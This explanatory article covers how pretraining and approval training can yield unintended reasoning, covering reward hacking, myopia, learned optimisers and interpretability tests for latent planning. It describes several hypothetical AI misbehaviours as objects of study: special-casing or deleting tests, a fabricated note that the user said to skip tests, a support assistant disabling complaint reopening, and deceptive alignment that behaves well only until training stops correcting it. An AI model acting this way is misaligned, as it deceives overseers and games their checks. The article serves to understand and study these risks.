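# How training on next-word prediction and human approval can produce reasoning that developers did not intend

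## The two training signals and what counts as unintended reasoning

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks that assign probabilities to text. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. First, the network predicts the next piece of text across trillions of words from the web, books and code. Then it answers requests, a person or a program scores the answers, and the developers adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages reward results without specifying how the network should reach them.

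Unintended reasoning, which can develop in that gap, is internal computation that training produced, that affects the output, and that the developers neither designed nor asked for. It need not be harmful. For example, training to predict one word at a time might produce a network that determines how a sentence will end before writing its start, which probably improves the sentence. A network that works out what its raters like to hear is less welcome. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, states that aspects of the model's "character, conduct, and cognition" will probably not fit that description.

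### Next-token prediction

The network handles text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on training language models, describes the basic loop: given the previous tokens, the model predicts the next one, and repeating the step produces a whole completion. During this first stage the text already exists, so a program can check each prediction against the token that really came next. The standard loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

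$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss at each position rises as this probability falls, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 4.6 at 0.01.

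The training program adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent. For each batch of text, it calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a tiny step that way. Reflection, an AI company, reports training its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens of text (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

A model trained only on next-word prediction is called a base model. It continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

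### Approval training

Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the recipe that was standard around the time ChatGPT came out. Developers first fine-tune the base model on roughly ten thousand example exchanges, mostly human-written, so that it answers questions in the expected format. Next they collect comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the usual loss for it, which for a single comparison is

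$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ the one they passed over, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. It's worth noticing how little goes in. The data record which answer the person picked, and nothing about whether they picked it for being true, for being polite or for being long.

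The last step is reinforcement learning, which means that the model produces its own answers, receives scores for them, and shifts toward whatever scored well. The developers maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is a collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the whole response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_\theta$ is the same kind of network as $p_\theta$ above, written in the notation of reinforcement learning. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is either the base model or, more often, its fine-tuned copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,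 measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

The penalty is there because the reward model makes errors. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximises the learned score alone may end up exploiting those errors. The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in the best possible solution, where the model's probability for each response is proportional to

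$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how training "tilts" the reference model toward high-reward responses. If two replies start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them two points higher, that reply ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, almost all the probability moves to the top-scoring responses among those the reference model could already produce.

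The model usually receives one reward for the complete response, and Lambert notes that implementations usually don't discount it over time. An early word therefore gets credit for how the whole answer turned out, which is one way a short-term objective can favour looking ahead.

### Graders that are not people

Lambert recounts that human feedback was once considered the only kind reliable enough for this training, but that this assumption broke down rapidly as models improved. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how developers then began to use outcomes that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or whether code passes a suite of tests. Open-ended tasks such as essays have no answer key, so for those developers write a rubric, a list of criteria. A language model marks the response on each criterion, and the marks are combined into one number. The drawback,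 according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that the training signal then depends heavily on the quality of whatever does the marking.

The objective has the same form in all of these cases, and only the source of $r$ changes. "Grader" here means that source, whether it is a person, a reward model, another language model or a set of tests.

The scale of reinforcement learning has grown a great deal. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million checkable tasks in four weeks, or about 41 attempts per second, which is too many for any team of people to read. People still write the tests and rubrics, and many recipes still mix in reward models that learned from preferences, but people no longer see most of the attempts they are rewarding.

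A model can pass a software test by editing the test, so Reflection's engineers added a second check. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they used a judge model with a rubric for cheating to review software attempts that passed the tests. They gave the judge only the final patch, the finished change to the code. Any attempt it flagged lost all credit for correctness. The engineers also monitored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, for signs of intent to cheat, but they put no direct training pressure on it. They had to revise the rubric during the run as the model found new ways to cheat.

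### What the scores leave open

The first objective depends on the weights $\theta$ only through the probabilities $p_\theta$, and the second only through $\pi_\theta$. So two networks that give the same probabilities on all the training material get the same score, even if their internal computations differ.

Suppose a web page contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". One network might have memorised the line from other copies of the page, while another might multiply. If both give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, both have a loss of 0.11, and training favours neither. On a line that is new to both networks, such as one with 17 × 26, the network that multiplies has the lower loss. Over trillions of tokens, training therefore steadily favours multiplication, even though nobody wrote a multiplication routine or decided that the network should have one.

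The same pressure favors any computation that improves the score, including ones the developers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. But gradient descent can only find computations that a long series of small steps can reach. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) says that gradient descent selects for low training loss but also has built-in biases, for instance toward simple goals, which are not necessarily desirable.

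The drift penalty ties the model to a known starting point by comparing the probabilities of responses. It therefore penalizes changes in what the model writes, but not changes in how the model arrives at the same text.

Some graders read the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) points to pipelines in which the grader scores the entire written response. This gives the grader more information, but the chain of thought is still text that the model produced, and it may leave out computation that shaped the answer. Training also affects a chain of thought that is hidden from the grader, because rewarding an answer normally raises the probability of the tokens that led up to it, including the reasoning.

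### How researchers look inside

Different methods can produce the same output, so checking for unintended reasoning often means measuring the network itself. A bread recipe can illustrate the few terms needed to describe these measurements. In the recipe, the list of ingredients comes first and the rising time comes later.

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes inside itself while processing an input. The weights stay fixed from one recipe to the next, but the activations change with every token. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one recognisable concept, such as "overnight". (A direction is a particular weighted combination of many of those numbers.)

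A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from activations. For example, a probe might use the activations at the moment the model writes the yeast quantity to predict whether the recipe will call for an overnight rise. Accurate predictions show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out whether it uses a feature. *Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken what it represents. *Ablation* means setting a feature to zero to see what changes in the output. If ablating the "overnight" feature leaves the recipe unchanged, the feature probably had little effect on it, although a network can also have a second way to produce the same result.

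A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at a given point in training. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared and which stage of training it followed. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of open models, traces one model's behaviour on a coding benchmark from checkpoint to checkpoint and separately audits its passing attempts for cheating.

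### An ability, a target and a goal

People arguing about unintended reasoning often conflate three claims: that a model has an ability nobody planned, that it works to win the grader's approval rather than to do the task, and that it has a goal that outlasts training. A goal requires some ability to plan, and seeking a grader's approval requires some ability to model the grader. Finding such an ability removes one reason to doubt the other two claims, but it doesn't show that either is true.

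**An unintended ability.** Bread that rises overnight needs only a pinch of yeast, while bread that rises in an hour needs a couple of teaspoons. Suppose a model writes "a pinch of yeast" in a recipe and, ten lines later, "leave overnight". It may have planned ahead, already representing the overnight rise internally when it wrote the quantity. Or it may have written a plausible quantity without a plan, then used the ingredient list to pick a rising time that fits. Both processes produce the same recipe, so a good recipe isn't evidence for either one.

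Researchers could test for planning by looking for a representation of the overnight rise in the model's activations at the yeast line, then replacing it with a representation of "one hour". If the model was planning, the amount of yeast should go up and the later instruction should change to match. Even a clean result would not show what the model is aiming at.

A programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that fails its tests. The assistant writes code that returns the expected answers only for the inputs in the tests. The Calvin University teaching slides *Training Pipeline* give this as a standard case of reward hacking, along with deleting the tests. Ngo and colleagues define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting a reward function that doesn't match its designer's preferences.

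That definition describes what the model did, and habit alone could produce that behavior, because special-casing the inputs earned reward before and the pattern got stronger. Saying that the model aims for approval is a stronger claim. It means that the model represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards (reward-seeking, for short). To support this claim, researchers have to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the task. They can keep the programming problem fixed, change only what the model has been led to believe about the scoring, and see whether its work changes. They also need to show that the model could have repaired the function properly, since a model that can't may fake a repair because it has no better option.

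The gap between approval and substance can be harder to spot in written answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model that assesses, for every rubric item, whether an ordinary grader would accept it and whether the answer supports it once text aimed at graders is discounted. An essay that claims to be complete without covering the subject could pass the first test and fail the second. The difference between the two verdicts measures how much credit came from text aimed at graders, but it doesn't show whether the model had any representation of a grader when it wrote the essay.

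**An unplanned goal that outlasts training.** Ngo and colleagues describe a model as planning toward an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This is a narrower claim than saying that a habit outlasts training, which is true of every habit in the weights once they stop changing.

Suppose a customer-support assistant is rewarded in training for every closed complaint, and the company gives it access to account settings only after release. A model that had learned a habit would keep using the soothing phrases that closed complaints in training, while one that had learned the goal of closing complaints might turn off customers' option to reopen them.

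A model would give evidence of an unintended goal if it competently pursued the same outcome in unfamiliar conditions and by new means, at the expense of what the company wanted. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from a model that simply becomes incompetent outside its training conditions, so clumsy failures don't count. It would help to block one route to the outcome and see whether the model takes another. The test also has to rule out that the model still treats the situation as an evaluation, because then it may just be working to satisfy a grader that isn't there. Such evidence is hard to get. In their 2025 revision, Ngo and colleagues still considered it an open question how much existing networks plan toward such goals, though they expected this planning to increase as developers build more capable systems.

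## Why a short-term objective can reward long-term reasoning

A developer who wants a model without long-term goals might score each output only on its immediate merit, so that planning ahead isn't rewarded. Next-token prediction already seems to work this way, because the loss at each position measures the prediction of a single token. In *Optimization and goals*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that planning can still develop through the part of the system that stores information for later.

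### An action function and a memory function

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes a machine that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of pursuing a goal. The follow-up question he considers most important is whether anyone can build an intelligent version without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. *Optimization and goals* examines that question for one simple design.

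The system controls a robot. At each step $t$ it receives an observation $x_t$ from the robot's sensors and produces an action $a_t$. It has two trained parts, which could both be neural networks:

$$a_t = A(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the system's memory, a list of numbers that starts as all zeros. The action function $A$ takes the memory and returns an action $a_t$. The memory function $S$ takes the old memory and the latest observation and returns the new memory. For each step, people supply a table $r_t$ of how much they approve of each possible action. Training adjusts $A$ and $S$ together to maximise the total approval, $\sum_t r_t(a_t)$.

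$A$ only labels each memory state with the most approved action, much as a spam filter labels emails, so it has no opportunity to plan. But what $S$ stores now affects the action at the next step and at every later step for which the information survives. The approvals at all of those steps count toward whether $S$ stored the right thing.

Memory is limited, so $S$ has to be selective. Suppose the robot sees where the car keys are and also what is on television. Storing the keys' location helps only if someone later asks for them, so a good $S$ has to predict what people will ask. Christiano expects a well-trained $S$ to also start long calculations early and store the partial results, since $A$ has little time to compute. If the robot saw a puzzle on a sheet of paper, $S$ might work out the answer over many steps in case it was useful later. He also expects $S$ to skip facts that will turn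 up again anyway, which requires predicting future observations and its own responses to them.

Designers would want all of this from a memory. But as a result, one half of a supposedly greedy system chooses between options by their long-run effects.

### How a false memory could pay

So far the forecasts affect only what the robot remembers, but they can start to guide its actions once those actions shape what it sees. In Christiano's mild example, a robot forgets where an item is, fails to find it, and gets a reminder. The reminder gives forgetting a benefit that $S$ could exploit.

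In his stranger example, $S$ stores a false memory that the user asked the robot to write something down. $A$ then chooses the most approved action, as always. Given the false memory, that action is writing, so the robot writes a note that nobody wanted and can read it from then on.

Some invented numbers show why this could be worthwhile. Say the unrequested note costs 2 points of approval now, and that having it to read raises approval by 0.1 in each of the next 100 rounds. The total effect is

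$$-2 + 100 \times 0.1 = +8$$

A greedy agent would reject the false memory because it loses 2 points immediately. Over all the rounds, though, the false memory gains a net 8 points, breaking even after 20 rounds. If the objective discounted each round by 5% relative to the one before, the later gains would total about 1.9 points, which is less than the initial loss. Christiano's objective has no discount, and approval training usually has none either.

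Christiano also gives an extreme version, which he calls facetious. $S$ stores a false memory of a request to build another AI whose goal is to maximise the robot's future approval. The robot gets no approval while it builds this AI and a great deal afterwards.

However, the 8 points depend on the note being there in later rounds. In Christiano's set-up, training uses recordings of an earlier version of the system controlling the robot. If a change to $S$ would make the new version write a note, the next 100 observations in the recording would still contain no note. The change loses 2 points and gains nothing, so training pushes against it.

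After release, the robot's actions do affect what it sees. Christiano argues that a good general-purpose learner would notice this new pattern and act on it, as it already acts on many similar ones. This is the weakest step of the argument, because it assumes that $S$ has learned something like "store whatever will lead to the most approval" and works out the answer afresh as conditions change. If $S$ had instead learned a large set of fixed habits that did well on the logs, it would probably keep following them.

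Christiano accepts that a weak enough $S$ would show no goals. He thinks a strong enough one might, but he doesn't know whether goals would appear before or after it reached human-level performance. He is troubled by having to rely on a system that behaves as intended only while it is good enough but not too good.

He considers four ways to respond, none of them free:

- Developers could assume that any capable system will have goals and design for that. This gives up on goal-free systems, which he thinks is premature.
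- They could change the training so that $S$ gets credit only for how useful its memory is at the very next step. But most of the value of a memory comes later, so they would have to hope that a rule learned for one step also works over longer spans.
- They could have people approve the memory updates as well as the actions. Engineers would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge, which may be a serious problem.
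- They could wait until the problem turns up. Christiano finds this tempting, because theory in this area is weak, but he would rather understand the problem in advance.

### Credit for later tokens in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which don't have separate action and memory functions but use their activations for similar purposes. The network computes a set of activations at each token, and a mechanism called attention lets it read them again when it processes later tokens. As *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the activations at each position therefore both help predict the next token and supply information for every later prediction.

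Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how training gives credit for both jobs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but it helps to imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $n$ is the length of the text, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

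with all the copies set equal to $\theta$. The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction that the network makes on the spot. The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to lower the loss at a later position. They have the same role as the later approvals in Christiano's sum.

These terms show that training can reward preparation, but not how much preparation happens. Information in the activations might be useful later for either of two reasons. Wu and colleagues call the first *pre-caching*, in which the network computes something for later use even though it is irrelevant to the next token. The second is their *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later.

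It can be hard to tell whether a model is preparing for later words or just predicting the next one. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2023) cites research in which language models began to retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appeared. The next word was almost certainly "is", so janus reads this as preparation for later words. But the text could also have continued "in Paris", in which case the location would have helped immediately.

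To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained networks with the $j > i$ terms removed, which they call myopic training. Later positions can still read what earlier ones computed, but training no longer adjusts that computation to reduce the later losses. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

The first experiment used an artificial task that nearly requires a model to compute values before it needs them. At each step $n$, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and either a 0 or a 1. The correct output is $x_n$ if it receives a 0, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if it receives a 1. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It would be easier to compute one sine at each step and store it, even though the current step's answer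 never uses it.

Networks with ordinary training learned to store the sine, and simple probes could read it from their activations. Networks with myopic training did poorly, with rescaled losses of 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 0.096 or less for the ordinary networks and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network stored the sine even in a version where the 1 came up only 1% of the time, which gave any given sine about a 90% chance of never being needed.

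The result was much weaker on real text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions at all. Access to earlier text therefore reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved about 94% of that reduction without any pre-caching. The ordinary model also sacrificed very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. When the researchers trained another network to predict only the next token while reading the ordinary model's stored activations, the loss fell by just 0.02. They concluded that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

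Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upward, the gap grew with model size, and they considered it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

This trend is less well supported than the GPT-2 result. The Pythia runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, because the dataset was too small to train the large ones from scratch. The myopic versions had to unlearn any pre-caching they started with, and larger models may have had more to unlearn. janus reports a similar trend from informal experiments at the company Conjecture, on eight transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. Myopic training worsened performance minimally at the smallest size and more as size increased, but the post gives no figures.

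These models are tiny by current standards, and 64-token passages are too short for long plans. If the trend holds, today's models do considerably more pre-caching, but that is an extrapolation.

The experiments also show roughly how much Christiano's second response might reduce performance, since myopic training is a stricter version of it. GPT-2 performed only slightly worse with myopic training, but the network trained on the sine task lost nearly all of its ability to do the task.

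*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) complicates the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs by considering another source of features that don't help predict the next token. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, it may compute a feature at one position only because that feature is useful at others. The paper tests this by training one set of weights for the positions before a chosen point and another for those after it, so the two groups don't share weights. Finding a feature that is useless for the next token therefore doesn't establish pre-caching.

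*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much a network's internal state reveals about the tokens it will produce later, and finds that this also depends on the task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens and faded steadily after that. On a long path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the destination, the state carried much more information about distant tokens. This statistical association doesn't show that a plan causes the output.

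### When search beats stored habits

A network can store useful information without comparing options, but Christiano's argument only works if $S$ compares possible memories by their predicted results. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce such a network in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through options, such as actions or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but a person did the searching for a shape that would work. A trained network that does its own searching is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

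Whether a network needs to search depends on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on it doesn't favor a network that searches. Chess has far too many positions to store a response for each, and the strongest programs of the time used a hand-written search guided by learned judgement. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network without a hand-written search would have to learn something similar to play chess well.

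They illustrate the effect of variety with a small model. It measures effort in bits, where one bit halves the number of options left. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$, and training divides whatever remains among all $N$ situations. The effort that goes into any one situation is then

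$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training finds the $x$ that makes this largest. Stored habits get thinner as $N$ rises, while the network can use its full search every time.

Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best network does 5 bits of search and relies on nearly 1,000 bits of stored tuning. With 100, it does 50 bits of search and relies on 75 bits of stored tuning. With 200, all the effort goes into search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, including that building a search takes the same effort however varied the environment is.

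Other pressures also favour search. One is a bias toward compact solutions, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than every turn of one very long maze. Being able to store intermediate results also helps, because it gives a search more time to run. And a network that has to predict people may need some internal model of how people choose between options, which it could then reuse. This applies particularly to language models, because people wrote most of the text they learn from.

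There are also reasons to expect less search. A partial search algorithm may be useless, so gradient descent might never reach a complete one. A penalty on running time favours rules learned in training over search. The paper also notes that developers at the time used much more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours working things out during training. This last reason is weaker now that models often write long chains of thought before they answer.

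If a learned optimiser does form, there are two objectives in play. Training chooses weights by the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, and the network chooses its behaviour by an objective of its own, $O_{\text{mesa}}$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

The model's internal objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, affects the training score only through the model's behaviour, $\pi_\theta$, so any internal objective that leads to good behaviour on the training tasks can score highly. For example, a cleaning robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner scores highly as long as the floor is the easiest place to find dust, but it might later vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

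Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training might even favor a substitute objective, because it may be simpler to represent and may save computation. For example, people care directly about food and pain, which is much quicker than working out how each meal or stubbed toe will affect the number of their descendants.

A substitute objective is especially troublesome if it extends beyond the current training episode. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has five attempts at a task, and training can change it after each of the first two but not after the others. The developers want it to go to corner A, while its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It reaches B three times if it goes to A twice and then switches, but only once if it goes to B on the first attempt, because training then corrects it. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. It requires the robot to have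 an objective that persists across changes to its weights, some model of the training objective, and an expectation that the corrections will stop.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments are theoretical. They believed that the machine-learning systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous learned optimisers, but warned that any particular network would be hard to check because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser.

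### A predictor cannot change its training text

A good objection to applying all this to next-token prediction is that the next word on a web page is whatever its author wrote, regardless of what the network predicts. The fixed logs in the robot example gave the same protection. janus calls such training consequence-blind, meaning that it does not reward an output for its effects on the world.

In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives an example of what this rules out. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. Imagine a shared network that reads the number 10 and passes its results to two output networks. The first must give the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and the second must give the 11th, 89. The second network is too small to work out 89 without help. The first could help by answering 55.0000000000034, which includes the previous Fibonacci number,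 34, in its last digits. The second could then add 34 and 55 to get 89.

Training does not reward this trick. The extra decimals make the first network's answer slightly wrong, and they can't help the second network, which receives the true answer, 55, instead of the first network's output. But both losses adjust the shared network's weights, so it may well give up some accuracy on 55 to make 89 easier to get.

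Next-token prediction rewards hidden preparation for later tokens, but not writing a particular token to make the rest of the text easier to predict. The objection holds against the false-memory payoff during this stage of training, but not against pre-caching or learned search.

Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, so a new model may train on text that earlier models influenced. janus thinks that this partly breaks the assumption and that the effect on training is unclear.

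During approval training, the model builds on text that it wrote itself, so what it writes early in an episode can affect its later score. For example, a coding assistant might write "the user said to skip the slow tests" in its working notes when the user never said this. If skipping the tests lets it finish within a time limit and score higher, training will make that false note more likely. This restores the payoff Christiano described, at least for effects that show up before the episode ends.

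### Myopic training and myopic thinking

*Open Problems with Myopia* cautions that myopic training, in which developers remove the credit for later effects, may produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it.

Thinking about the future can improve the current answer. For example, working out how an opponent might reply several moves later can help predict a strong chess player's next move. Myopic training in the style of Wu and colleagues removes the credit for preparing for later tokens, but it still rewards forecasting what comes later if the forecast improves the next guess. Approval scores can also reflect an answer's expected later consequences if the person giving the scores looks ahead.

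Myopic training may also fail to determine how far into the future a model's goal extends. Suppose a support assistant is scored every evening on the complaints it closed that day, and nothing it does in training affects the following day. An assistant that aims to close complaints today would behave the same in training as one that aims to close as many as possible over the years, so training on their scores would not favor the short-term goal.

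A system whose objective covers only the present could still act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it, but it might reason that the agent in the previous episode was nearly identical and probably made the same choice. The current agent gets −9 if both press and 0 if neither does, so by this reasoning it would not press the button.

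Uncertainty can have the same effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step, and the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step, pressing lowers its own expected score now. In both cases the agent gives up a sure point for the sake of other episodes, much like the robot that goes to corner A until training ends.

Such reasoning may not survive training. One commenter on the post expects standard reinforcement learning to push agents away from this kind of cooperation, given suitable training environments. That seems right for the button, because pressing it earns the agent one more point in the episode being scored. But this pressure ends when training ends, and it applies only to situations that came up during training.

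An auditor can read the training code to see whether later losses can adjust earlier computation. There is no comparable way to check for myopic thinking, and *Open Problems with Myopia* acknowledges that the term's precise meaning is still unclear.

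## Testing whether a next-word predictor plans ahead

Pre-caching shows that a network prepares information for later words. Planning also requires the later word to influence the words before it, as the overnight rise in the bread recipe would have to influence the amount of yeast. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define *latent planning* by two conditions. The model's activations must hold a representation of a later word or concept that

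- causes the model to produce that word or concept, with at least one other token in between (*forward planning*), and
- causes the model to write a lead-up that suits it (*backward planning*).

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the first condition holds. But the model would write "is" next whichever city was the capital, so the second condition fails and this isn't planning.

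### Why decoding a future word does not prove planning

Many earlier studies looked for plans by training probes to predict future words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can succeed at this even if the model doesn't plan. Suppose a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which only requires adding two each time. When it has just written 4, a probe could correctly predict that it will write 10 three numbers later, because the activations contain the 4 and the probe can learn that 4 leads to 10.

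The same problem occurs in real models. Hanna and Ameisen repeated a probing experiment by Zhichen Dong and colleagues (2025), in which a model reads the first sentence of a children's story and adds a sentence that introduces a new animal. Before the model wrote anything, a probe predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe did well in almost every layer, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect).

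The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, this swap should have produced the second prompt's animal. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and most of the time the original animal stayed.

One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but plenty of other animals are small and curious, so the model did not need to choose a fox before it reached the word. The probe may instead have picked up on the story's setting, which makes some animals likelier than others.

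### The test in six steps

English offers a convenient test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has probably taken "accountant" into account. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a task in which the next word depends on a later one, and check that the model can produce the later word. Score the rarer answer separately. In Hanna and Ameisen's 458 descriptions, 77% call for "a", so a model that always writes "a" looks fairly good overall.
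2. Find candidate features. These are features that stand for the later word and are already active at the end of the prompt, before the article.
3. Ablate them in the examples that the model gets right. If the model was using them, it should get worse at choosing the article.
4. Amplify them in the examples that the model gets wrong, and see whether it improves. Almost any interference can damage a network, so an improvement is harder to explain away.
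5. Repeat both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features that are active at the same position.
6. Block the indirect paths, by changing the candidate features again while holding the model's other features at their original values. If the full effect survives, the "accountant" feature may simply push toward the word "an" directly. If the effect shrinks, some of it was passing through other features, such as ones that choose between "a" and "an".

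Step 2 is the most technically complex because the raw activations are hard to interpret. Each number often responds to several unrelated things. Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*, extra networks that learn to reproduce the output of one part of the model using a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which are zero on any given input. Each transcoder had 163,840 units. A unit usually responds to one concept, which researchers can identify by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to predict.

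A program then calculates how much each active feature raises the activation of each later one. The resulting map, called a *feature circuit*, runs from the prompt through the features to the next word. The researchers automatically selected candidate features that met either of two criteria: the feature promoted the expected noun, or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

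### "An accountant" in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen ran the test on five sizes of Qwen-3, an open family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. All five chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model was that accurate with "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

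The small models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In a companion task, the prompt describes five dogs, four of which leave, and the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number remaining. The small models could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for accounting were active at the word "is". They fed into features that promote words beginning with "acc", which then activated features that promote "an". The accounting features also fire on ordinary text about accountants, so they aren't specific to planning.

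Setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" and barely affected "a". Multiplying them by five in the examples the model had gotten wrong greatly improved performance on "an", with almost no effect on "a". This difference makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses the upcoming noun mainly to switch to "an". Zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance, but amplifying them never produced the same improvement.

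With the other features frozen, zeroing the planning features did less damage, and amplifying them hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the accounting features' push toward "an" therefore passes through the features that choose the article.

The interventions also worked on the dog example, where the model is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a unit. Hanna and Ameisen use this to argue against the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. They also tested ten Chinese sentences in which the noun determines the measure word before it, much as English speakers say a "loaf" of bread. Swapping in the planning features from another sentence produced that sentence's measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

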